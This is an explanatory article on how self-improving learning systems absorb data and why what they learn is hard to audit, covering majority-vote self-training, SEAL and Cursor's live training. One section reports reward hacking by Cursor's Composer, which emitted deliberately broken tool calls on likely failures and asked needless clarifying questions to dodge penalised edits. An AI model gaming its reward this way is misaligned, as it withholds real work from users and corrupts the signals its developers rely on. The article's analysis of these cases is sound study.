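# Self-improving unsupervised learning systems: how they absorb data, and why what they learn is hard to audit or reverse

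## What are self-improving unsupervised learning systems?

A self-improving unsupervised learning system is a machine learning system that finds patterns in data that people haven't labeled with correct answers, and keeps changing as it processes more data, including data it produced itself. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, are the main current example. Developers first train them on enormous amounts of unlabeled text, and increasingly use the models themselves to generate, select and grade material for further training. Older, simpler examples include programs that sort songs or customers into groups and redraw the groups as new records arrive.

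Such systems are hard to inspect and correct, largely because of how they store what they have learned. A very small model is enough to show this.

### Weights, loss and one training step

A model is a calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a weight as a value that a model multiplies by another value. Training is the search for weights that give good outputs. The loss measures how bad an output is, and grows as the output moves further from the right answer. Most modern systems reduce the loss by gradient descent. Google's *Linear regression* lesson describes this as a loop that calculates the loss with the current weights, finds the direction of change that would lower it, moves the weights a small amount in that direction, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

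Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts an output by multiplying the input by w. If w is 1 and a training record pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6, the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low. The loss, here the square of the error, is 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss at this value of w, which is 2 × (prediction − correct output) × input, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising w will lower the loss. How far to raise it depends on the learning rate, a multiplier that the developer chooses. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The model now predicts 3.6 for the same input, and the loss falls to 5.76.

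After this step the whole model is the number 1.8, and nobody can recover the 2 and the 6 from it. Records pairing 4 with 6 or 1 with 9 also have a gradient of −16 at the starting weight, so either would have moved w from 1 to exactly 1.8. The next record moves the weight again, starting from 1.8.

Real models do the same thing with far more numbers. The largest model described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) has about 379 billion weights. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much to raise or lower each weight for a whole batch of records at once. A single record changes many weights, each of which is also changed by many other records. The finished weights of that model take up 758 gigabytes, while the training data the team released for its family of six models takes up 21.6 terabytes, so the weights are far too small to be an archive of the text.

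Large models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, especially passages that occur often. But the file contains no separate entry for such a passage that an engineer could find and delete.

### Learning with and without answers

The one-weight example is supervised learning, because each record came with its correct output. A spam filter learns this way from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. Unsupervised learning uses data without human-given answers, and it takes two main forms here.

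One kind of unsupervised learning is clustering, which groups similar items without labels such as "ballad". Suppose a program must sort five songs, with tempos of 60, 70, 80, 120 and 130 beats per minute, into two groups. A common method, k-means, starts with two provisional centres, such as 60 and 130, and assigns each song to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, which gives 70 and 125, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. A sixth song at 90 would join the slower group and shift its centre to 75. Google's glossary mentions that a music recommendation service can use such clusters, so the grouping can affect what listeners hear.

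The other form is next-word prediction, the basis of language models. Given a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris", the training procedure shows the model everything but the last word and checks what probability it gave to "Paris". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 2.30 if the model gave "Paris" 10%, and 2.12 if a training step raises that to 12%. The arithmetic is the same as in supervised learning, but the answer comes from the text itself. Many researchers therefore call this self-supervised learning, and some of them count it as a branch of unsupervised learning. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

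### The stages of training

*Controllable AI* (2026) describes three successive stages of training a language model. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next word across a huge general corpus and gives it most of its abilities. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller set of labelled data, made up of example requests with good responses, and shapes how the model answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may encode human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

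Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and the later training stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, but it usually means a shorter run on more specialised data such as code and mathematics.

The K2 Team describes how this worked for one large model. Pre-training used 15.1 trillion tokens, and mid-training used about 1.9 trillion more. The team then used reinforcement learning to make five specialist versions, for tasks such as search and scientific reasoning, and merged their weights into one model. Supervised fine-tuning came last, which reverses the order in *Controllable AI*. About 10 trillion tokens of the model family's pre-training text were synthetic, meaning a machine generated them.

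Each stage starts from a checkpoint produced by the previous stage. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints for its six models. Developers can use checkpoints to resume training, compare versions of a model or return to an earlier one. But because all later stages build on the pre-trained weights, an unwanted effect from an early stage can pass into every later version.

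### The self-improvement loop

A self-improvement loop is a cycle that uses data a system processes or produces to change that system. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require the cycle to be autonomous, running without people who annotate or correct as it goes, and continuous, with each round building on the results of the last. The system need not do everything itself, since separate teacher models and automated graders may take part. In each round, the model gathers or generates candidate data, a filter keeps the most useful part, training updates the weights, and automated tests measure the result and guide the next round.

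Few systems meet the full definition. Yang and colleagues present the complete cycle as a vision, and note that most research still works on single stages. The K2 Team's 3.7-billion and 7-billion-weight models are a borderline case because they learned from their own behaviour, but in a single correction that people had planned. Both models tended to get stuck repeating themselves, so the team collected examples of this from their outputs and used them in a brief extra stage of training.

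A loop can get its training signal from raw unlabelled data. For example, a developer can continue next-word prediction on text that appeared after the original training ended. The model can also influence which text is used. Yang and colleagues describe a web crawler, Craw4LLM, that scores pages by their likely value for pre-training before fetching them. They report that it reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while crawling 21% of the pages.

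A second source is the pseudo-label, an answer that the model generates and training then treats as correct. In majority-vote training, for instance, the model answers a question many times and the most frequent answer becomes the label. If the model makes the same error consistently, training can therefore reinforce it. An outside check, such as running a program's tests, guards against this to the extent that the check is sound.

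The third source is users' behaviour. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that the reply should have been only yes or no. The method compares the probability of each token in the original reply with and without the complaint in the model's context. Training then favours the tokens that the complaint makes more likely and discourages those it makes less likely. Users' edits to a draft can also provide training data. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats an edit as a preference for the new version over the old, as an example to imitate, or as a penalty that grows with the amount of rewriting. Some coding assistants already learn from how programmers use them.

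Learning from users needs no hand labelling, but it is not strictly unsupervised, because users supply the labels, often without meaning to. These are indirect labels, which Google's glossary calls proxy labels. Its example is using pictures of people carrying umbrellas to tell whether it is raining, which fails where people carry umbrellas against the sun. Similarly, a user who stops complaining may be satisfied or may have given up.

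### When the weights change

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that the weights of deployed language models mostly stay fixed. Such a model is frozen, so conversations with it do not change its weights. The developer may still log the conversations and later use them to train a new version. This is retraining in batches, and users see its effects only when the new version replaces the old one. In a continually updated model, the weights change in small steps as data arrives, so the model may differ from one day to the next.

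*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) places batch retraining and continual updating on a spectrum. At the batch end, developers retrain on all the data, either on a schedule or when performance drops. At the continual end, each change builds on earlier ones.

Developers have reasons both to update a released model and to leave it frozen. A frozen model becomes outdated, and *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes retraining the largest models from scratch as prohibitively expensive, which makes smaller updates attractive. But a released model's benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one specific set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the loss of that certification, ahead of computing time, as the main drawback of updating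 a model in service.

### Learning without changing the weights

A system can also learn while its weights stay frozen. Many language models now run as agents, programs that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent can store notes (memories, skills or instructions) outside the weights and reuse them later. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes this as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Before acting, the agent retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. Afterwards it records what happened, and may merge, correct or discard older notes. For example, if a user has corrected the date format three times, the agent might merge those records into one note of the format the user prefers. An agent can also store notes as code. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, saves each working routine as a program, and Du reports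 that it advanced through the game's technologies 15.3 times faster than earlier agents.

What a system learns is easier to inspect and undo when it is stored as notes than when it is stored in weights. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes stored notes as "visible and editable discrete units". An engineer can search them, read them and erase a line. *Always-On Agents* (2026) contrasts this with weights, where a fact has no separate entry to delete. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes memory in weights as compact and immediately available but difficult to audit and delete, and recommends keeping external records of where each change came from.

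Du warns that one bad note can mislead an agent for many steps. Deleting the note does not delete the summaries and routines that the agent has since built from it. Notes also cannot always replace training. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), methods that revised only the model's instructions adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning on the weights handled changed facts best, though unreliable rewards disrupted it. Some systems use both and train an agent's accumulated notes into its weights, where people can no longer read them.

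### Deletion, unlearning, rollback and audit

When people ask for a system to "forget" something or be corrected, they may mean any of four tasks. Suppose a company retrains its assistant at the end of every month, starting from the previous month's checkpoint. In July, a customer asks the company to remove a conversation from May that contained medical details.

Deletion removes the record from wherever the company stores it, such as logs, training files and the assistant's notes. Lawmakers had this task in mind when they gave Europeans a right to erasure. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, notes that the right was workable for structured data, as when Google removed links from its search index. Deleting the May conversation does not change the weights of the May and June checkpoints.

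Unlearning changes the trained model so that it behaves as if the conversation had never been in the training data. The conversation is called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. Unlearning succeeds if the model behaves like the retrained reference, a model trained again on the retain set alone. Training that reference would remove the conversation's influence, and Liu suggests that companies could collect removal requests and satisfy them together at the next full retraining. However, in *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge retraining large models from scratch infeasible in most cases. The methods they survey try to remove only the chosen information while preserving the model's other abilities.

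Rollback returns the system to an earlier checkpoint or set of notes. Going back to the April checkpoint would remove the conversation's influence, along with everything else the assistant learned in May and June. It would not help if the same details were also in the pre-training text, because the April weights would already reflect them.

An audit examines a system without changing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies building the most advanced models, defines an audit as rigorous third-party evaluation against relevant standards, along with verification of the developer's claims. In the customer's case, an auditor would ask whether the conversation had entered the May training run, what the company did about it, and whether the current model still shows its effects. To answer those questions, the auditor would need access to training data, logs and intermediate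 checkpoints. The K2 Team notes that developers rarely release these, even when they publish the finished weights.

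## How can a model improve itself without labelled answers?

A model can learn from questions without labelled answers because its most common answer is often right, even when most of its attempts are wrong. Majority-vote training therefore rewards each attempt that matches the most common answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a test's questions without showing it the answers.

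### Training on the majority vote

Each round of TTRL has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question 64 times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. Each attempt that agrees with the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and every other attempt gets 0.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that rewarded attempts become more likely. This step uses only 32 of the 64 attempts, to save computing time.

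The next round starts from the updated weights, so the pseudo-labels can change as the model does. The update compares each reward with the average for the same question. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, give an example with 32 attempts, of which 18 share one wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 are wrong in other ways. The average reward is 18/32, or about 0.56. The 18 wrong attempts score 0.44 above the average, so training makes them more likely. The 10 correct attempts score 0.56 below it and become less likely. ("Majority" in this literature means the most common answer, even if its share is under half.)

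The method nevertheless produced large gains. In the June 2025 version of the paper, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about 7 billion weights, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest problems. The model was trained on the same questions used to test it, though it also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. Training on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, slightly lowered its score there, from 29.1% to 27.7%. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 68.1% for the same model after TTRL and describes the training as being on AIME 2024, but that figure matches the TTRL paper's score on AMC, a different contest.

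Training can still help when the vote is wrong on most questions. On AIME 2024, the pseudo-label was at first correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose a wrong answer wins with 5 of 32 attempts, and the other 27 are wrong in different ways. Those 27 get a reward of 0, as they would if the true answer were known. But training encourages the 5 winning attempts, which are also wrong, so a high share of correct rewards can be misleading. In a run on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, Shen and colleagues found that about 94% of rewards were correct near the end, but 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers.

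### A model that writes its own training data

In TTRL, the model supplies the answers and the developer sets everything else. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) has the model write the training material as well. Its method, SEAL, uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of statements that follow from the passage. Training on those statements produces an updated copy of the model, which then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop samples several self-edits for each passage, uses each copy's score as the reward, and trains the model to write more like the self-edit that scored highest.

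The test used reading-comprehension questions from the SQuAD dataset. Without the passages, the original model answered 32.7% correctly. Training on each passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, and adding the model's own statements raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, accuracy reached 47.0%. With statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, it was 46.3%.

A second experiment used visual puzzles, and the self-edits also included update settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The share of self-edits that led to a correct solution rose from 20% to 72.5%. This evidence is weaker because the evaluation used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected as solvable with good settings. A self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes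 that SEAL restricts it to training data and settings.

SEAL still uses some labelled data. Zweiger and colleagues used questions and answers that came with each passage and suggest model-written ones as a future step, although He and colleagues describe SEAL as writing its own from unlabelled text. Zweiger and colleagues also found that scores on earlier passages gradually fell as the model absorbed new ones. SEAL has one advantage over TTRL for an auditor, which is that its self-edits are readable text. A developer who keeps them has a record of what each update taught the model, though not of what else it changed in the weights.

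### Why the majority answer grows

He et al. call a reward intrinsic if it comes entirely from the model's own outputs, as the majority vote does. They show mathematically how repeated training on such a reward affects the model. They start from a common form of reinforcement learning that maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the previous model. The strength of this penalty, or regularisation, is b.

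The ideal result of one round multiplies the old probability of each attempt by e^(reward/b), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Attempts that give the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their factor is e^(1/b). All others have a reward of 0 and a factor of 1. If p is the share of the majority answer before the round, its share afterwards is:

p' = p e^(1/b) / (p e^(1/b) + 1 − p)

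If p = 0.4 and b = 1, the top of the fraction is 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087, and the new share is 1.087 / (1.087 + 0.6) = 0.64. A second round gives 0.83 and a third 0.93. A weaker penalty speeds this up, and with b = 0.5 a single round reaches 0.83.

The formula does not use the correct answer. If the majority answer is right, a model that was right 40% of the time is right 93% of the time after three rounds. If the majority answer is wrong and the model initially gave the right answer 30% of the time, three rounds cut that to about 3.5%. He et al. call this process sharpening, because it concentrates the model's outputs on the answers it already gave most often.

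In each step, real training moves only part of the way towards the ideal. The researchers trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per step so that chance hardly affected the vote. On one problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. On all four, the share ended above 98% and the majority answer never changed.

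Taking a majority vote over more attempts does not help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error: chance, when a small sample happens to favour an answer that is not the model's most likely one, and bias, when the model's most likely answer is wrong. More attempts reduce errors from chance but make errors from bias more likely. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time, a vote among 11 attempts is wrong about 75% of the time, and a vote among 65 is wrong about 95% of the time. The researchers conclude that identifying this bias generally requires outside supervision, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

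### Early gains, then collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general model, on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. One version learned from majority votes among its own attempts, and the other from the true answers. At first the two did about equally well on three contest benchmarks, with the majority-vote version sometimes ahead. Later its accuracy fell, while agreement among its attempts kept rising.

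The researchers then varied the randomness of the attempts, the batch size, the penalty and the number of attempts per question. Nearly all settings eventually failed. Using more attempts in each vote made training less stable. Training with 32 attempts per question collapsed within 180 steps, while training with 8 stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes. The penalty helped little in practice, since adding a small one delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

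To see whether the early gains came from corrected mistakes, the researchers also trained the same model on 25 problems, one at a time. These runs rewarded the model's confidence in its own text instead of using a vote. In 22 of the 25, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one.

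Intrinsic rewards fail in different ways, depending on how they measure confidence:

- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting degrades slowly. So does self-certainty, which rewards next-word predictions that are far from an even spread over all words.
- **Very short answers.** Some methods reward the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At 90% per token, ten tokens have a joint probability of 35% and a hundred tokens about 0.003%, so training favours brevity over reasoning.
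- **Repetition.** Methods that average the model's uncertainty over all tokens remove the advantage of short answers but create another shortcut. A phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict, so repeating it lowers the average.

In *SPINE*, Wu, George and colleagues (2025) also saw answers get shorter under majority voting before accuracy fell. Training was more stable when they updated the model on only the 20% of tokens where it was least certain, which tend to be the points where its reasoning could branch.

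### When small datasets avoid collapse

Models can avoid collapse when they train on small sets of questions. When He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO-17k, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Training on the 40 problems of a single contest was also stable, and scores improved on that contest and on another. This supports TTRL's original use, adapting a model to a small, specific set of questions.

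Training stayed stable even when the researchers used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model became more confident in those wrong answers, but its scores on other contests still rose. The researchers suggest that training on a small dataset changes the model's behaviour only locally, and they measured a much smaller shift in its outputs with 32 problems than with 512.

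*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) tests a more specific explanation of collapse, which is that training problems affect one another through the weights they share. The sharpening formula treats each problem separately, but a step that strengthens one answer also affects others. In the paper's experiments, removing the direction of change that the problems had in common prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse also got worse with more training problems, as this explanation predicts.

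### Repairing wrong votes

Several methods from 2026 try to stop wrong majorities from becoming training targets. The simplest withholds the reward when the vote is close. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the attempts and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain. With 32 attempts per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 26.9% on AIME 2025 using this method, against 16.8% with TTRL. However, the rule would still reward a wrong answer with a clear majority, such as the one in the earlier example, which has 56% of the attempts against 31% for the right answer.

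Another approach is to have the model judge its answers instead of counting votes. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues have the model summarise one attempt for each distinct answer, compare the summaries and choose the most plausible. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points more than with TTRL. The model can now choose a correct answer that few attempts reached, but the judge is still the model being trained and may share the blind spots that produced the wrong majority. *Co-RL* (2026) raises the same concern about all rewards that come from the model being trained, and proposes using a diverse group of models instead.

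Shen and colleagues add outside information by training a separate checker on a limited set of questions with known answers. They concentrate on majority answers that are wrong and minority answers that are correct, then freeze the checker. When the model trains on new questions, the checker evaluates the most common answer first and, if it rejects that, the second most common. If it accepts neither, no attempt gets a reward. In the earlier example, a working checker would reject the 18 wrong attempts and reward the 10 correct ones.

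This method beat TTRL in all nine configurations of model, test and checker tried. When both reward rules were applied to the same 92,160 attempts, the checker cut rewards for wrong answers by 73%, but it also withheld more rewards from correct ones. In one comparison, the trained checker still accepted 18% of wrong answers, down from 52% before training. The improvement also depends on someone supplying labelled questions, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that correcting wrong majorities generally requires outside supervision.

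### Checks from outside the model

For some tasks, a program can do the outside check without human answers. He et al. point out that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. A computer can run code against its tests, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm in seconds a proof that took a mathematician weeks to find. The result doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and it stays equally reliable as the model improves. For these reasons, He et al. expect external rewards to avoid the limits of sharpening.

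Their experiment supports this only indirectly. It used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed solutions and checked them itself, following written instructions. This worked much better than rewarding confidence, and accuracy kept rising without collapse. But because the model was still checking its own work, the experiment is better evidence for the value of an easy checking task than for the value of an independent checker. A version of the model trained to follow instructions did well with both sets of checking instructions tested, while the base version succeeded with only one.

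A second model may not be a reliable outside check either. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tested three separate models that graded reasoning steps, again without known final answers. With all three, accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2% within 40 training steps. A grader that learned from data can wrongly give some answers high scores, and training then reinforces those answers, whereas a proof checker applies fixed rules. But a proof checker confirms only the statement it receives, and a wrong program can pass weak tests. Many tasks, such as giving advice or summarising a document, have no comparable check.

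### Rising rewards can hide falling accuracy

Without labelled answers, a developer sees only the reward and the level of agreement during training. In self-rewarded training, both can improve while the model gets worse. In an extreme test, He and colleagues computed the votes once for 1,024 questions and then made 1,024 updates using those fixed votes. The reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three contest benchmarks fell to zero.

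Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through TTRL training. Across three models and two benchmarks, accuracy dropped on 21.6% of problems, while the models newly learned to solve only 0.7%. The worst case was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, where 53.8% of problems got worse and 0.2% were newly learned. These losses were hidden in the model's average score because gains on problems it could already partly solve outweighed them. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, only 0.8% of problems got worse.

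The same researchers found a warning sign that needs no labels, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. This "flip rate" rises while the majority shifts between answers, then drops as one answer becomes dominant, often before accuracy visibly falls. They used it to weaken or skip risky updates and to give small rewards to common minority answers. On the Llama model, this cut the share of damaged problems from 60.2% to 28.0%. But a low flip rate can also mean the model has settled on the right answer, and a wrong answer that leads from the start may never cause a flip.

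Even detecting collapse can require the true answers. He et al. propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how well it would respond to ordinary reinforcement learning, and say that this needs no labels. Yet they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match the true ones, which can't be calculated without known answers. An auditor of a self-rewarded system therefore needs labelled questions kept out of training and saved checkpoints to test on them. Comparing the checkpoints question by question can reveal which correct answers the model has lost, and roughly when.

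## How do deployed systems learn from the people who use them?

Many consumer assistants learn about their users by storing notes, and their developers may also train on batches of users' conversations later. One coding assistant's developer has cut the time between use and training to a few hours.

### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The company's own model, Composer, reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning (RL) on live use:

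1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of use.
2. Cursor's software converts those responses into rewards.
3. Training works out how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Automated tests, including the company's own CursorBench, look for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and starts collecting responses to it.

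A round takes about five hours, so a programmer may work with several versions of Composer in one day.

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is fairly easy to simulate but the person directing it is not, and that training on live use avoids this problem. Using people's reactions quickly matters because the rewards then describe the model Cursor is currently training. If the reactions are to an older version, training is more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps. Even fresh reactions are noisy, and progress shows only with large batches, so one programmer's reaction makes up a tiny part of any update.

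Cursor tested the result in an A/B test, giving different versions to different users. For Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that the training rewards, so they are weak evidence that the code got better. Users typically react within an hour of an edit, but a security hole may take months to surface. The figures are also for an older model, since outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) recorded Composer 2.5 in service that November.

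### Two ways around the reward

Training a model on users' live reactions can lead to reward hacking, where the model gets high rewards without doing what the developer wanted. Jackson and colleagues report two cases.

The first involved tool calls, the structured requests Composer sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Suppose Composer would fail a task 70% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt would earn −0.4 on average, while a broken call would earn 0. Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

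The second case was harder to spot because the behaviour is often useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward function Composer always benefited from asking more. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

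Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. This argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in both failures it did not. In the second, users presumably found needless questions annoying, yet the reward still favoured them. To notice the problem, staff had to be watching the editing rate, which was not part of the reward. Users are also unlikely to report faults they cannot see. A programmer who accepts a plausible but insecure edit sends the same signal as one who accepts a good edit.

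### Turning experience into notes and then into weights

Both of Cursor's failures came from converting reactions into a numerical reward. Two research methods from 2026 skip that conversion and learn directly from text.

The first is Online Experiential Learning, which Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026). It is designed for the usual case in which a developer's servers have no access to the environment where a customer runs the model. The servers can receive only a record of what the model did and what text the environment returned. The method uses these records in two stages.

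In the first stage, the model reads the records one at a time. With each record, it also sees all earlier notes and is asked to write one or two new rules or strategies that would be useful beyond that case. A program keeps only the lines that begin with a fixed label and adds them to the notes. After 25 or 50 records, the developer has a readable set of notes, and repeating the process with different random choices gives ten such sets.

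The second stage trains the notes into the model's weights. A frozen copy of the model receives the notes and a situation from a recorded game. The copy in training receives only the situation and writes a response. At each token of the response, training moves its probabilities towards the frozen copy's. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. For each possible token, it multiplies the trained copy's probability by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the frozen copy's, then adds up the results.

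Suppose the move "right" leads into a hole. The copy without notes gives "right" and "down" probabilities of 50% each, while the copy with notes gives them 10% and 90%. The loss is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. If training shifts the first copy to 20% and 80%, the loss falls to about 0.04, and the model mostly avoids the hole even without notes. The improved model then goes back into use, and its new records are used for another round of training.

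Dong and colleagues tested this on two small text games whose rules the model had to discover. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, a 4-billion-weight model won 7.5% of games at first, 18.2% with the notes in its input, and 21.4% after one round of training on them. Raw game records helped much less, and the model won 10.9% of games with them in its input and 7.8% after training on them. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid with holes, a 1.7-billion-weight model won 7.3% at first, 23.8% with its own notes in its input, and 31.1% after training on them. It won only 22.7% after training on a larger model's notes, perhaps because they described strategies it could not carry out.

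Notes alone stop helping after a while because they fill up the model's input. Training frees that space, and in these experiments the trained model also did better than the one reading the notes. It still followed unrelated instructions about as well as before. But one game used a three-by-three grid and the other a single box, and neither involved human users, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform in messy real work. The method also doesn't check that the notes are true. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), which introduced the second stage, also applied it to mathematics problems without using their answers.

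Like SEAL's self-edits, the notes leave a readable record of each round, but deleting one after training changes nothing in the weights.

### Learning from a follow-up message

The second method replaces the notes with the user's next message, such as the complaint about "YES, water is wet" in the earlier example. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, divides each token's probability with the complaint included by its probability without it, and uses the logarithm of that ratio as the token's score. If "water" falls from 20% to 1%, its score is ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0, and training makes that word much less likely in such replies. A token that rises from 60% to 90% scores about +0.4. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model hardly changes.

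The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, which contained about 50,000 replies with a follow-up. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five main benchmark scores. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares replies with those of a reference model, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

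These conversations came from a collection that had been filtered for signs of feedback, leaving only about 3% of the original data. When trained on unfiltered conversations, Qwen3-8B reached 50.7% on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse on the hard prompts. Imitating the logged replies worked far worse than learning from users' reactions to them, and cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9%. Older models had written many of those replies, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

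The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the adapted Qwen3-4B beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite taste after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. The same model played the user and judged the results, so real people might be harder to satisfy.

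*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes the switch as unlearning an outdated preference, but the experiment did not test whether any trace of the first 250 interactions remained. The paper also warns that the method does not distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Notes that users can read and delete

Most personalisation in consumer products works through stored notes. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that the coding agent Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Microsoft's Copilot picks up details such as a user's name, interests and goals. Users can also tell it what to remember, as in Microsoft's example "Remember that I like gardening".

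If a user deletes a saved memory about gardening, the model no longer receives it. Training on a conversation leaves no such entry to delete. Microsoft, for example, lets Copilot users view, edit and delete individual memories, but they can exclude only future conversations from training.

Even with notes, users can check only what the system shows them. Microsoft tells users to ask Copilot "What do you know about me?" and to repeat the question after a deletion. The model replies with a summary that could leave something out, so a plain list of the entries would be stronger evidence. Clearing all memories leaves the conversation history in place, and users who want to keep a particular conversation out of personalisation have to delete it from that history.

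### Weights for one organisation or one person

Organisations can now buy or build models whose weights reflect their own data. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models*, reports that Microsoft's Foundry platform lets customers adapt supported models to their data with reinforcement learning, while Microsoft runs the computing. In a preview feature, a customer's experts rate and comment on records of what an agent did, and those comments are used to improve it. Each improved version becomes the baseline for the next. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

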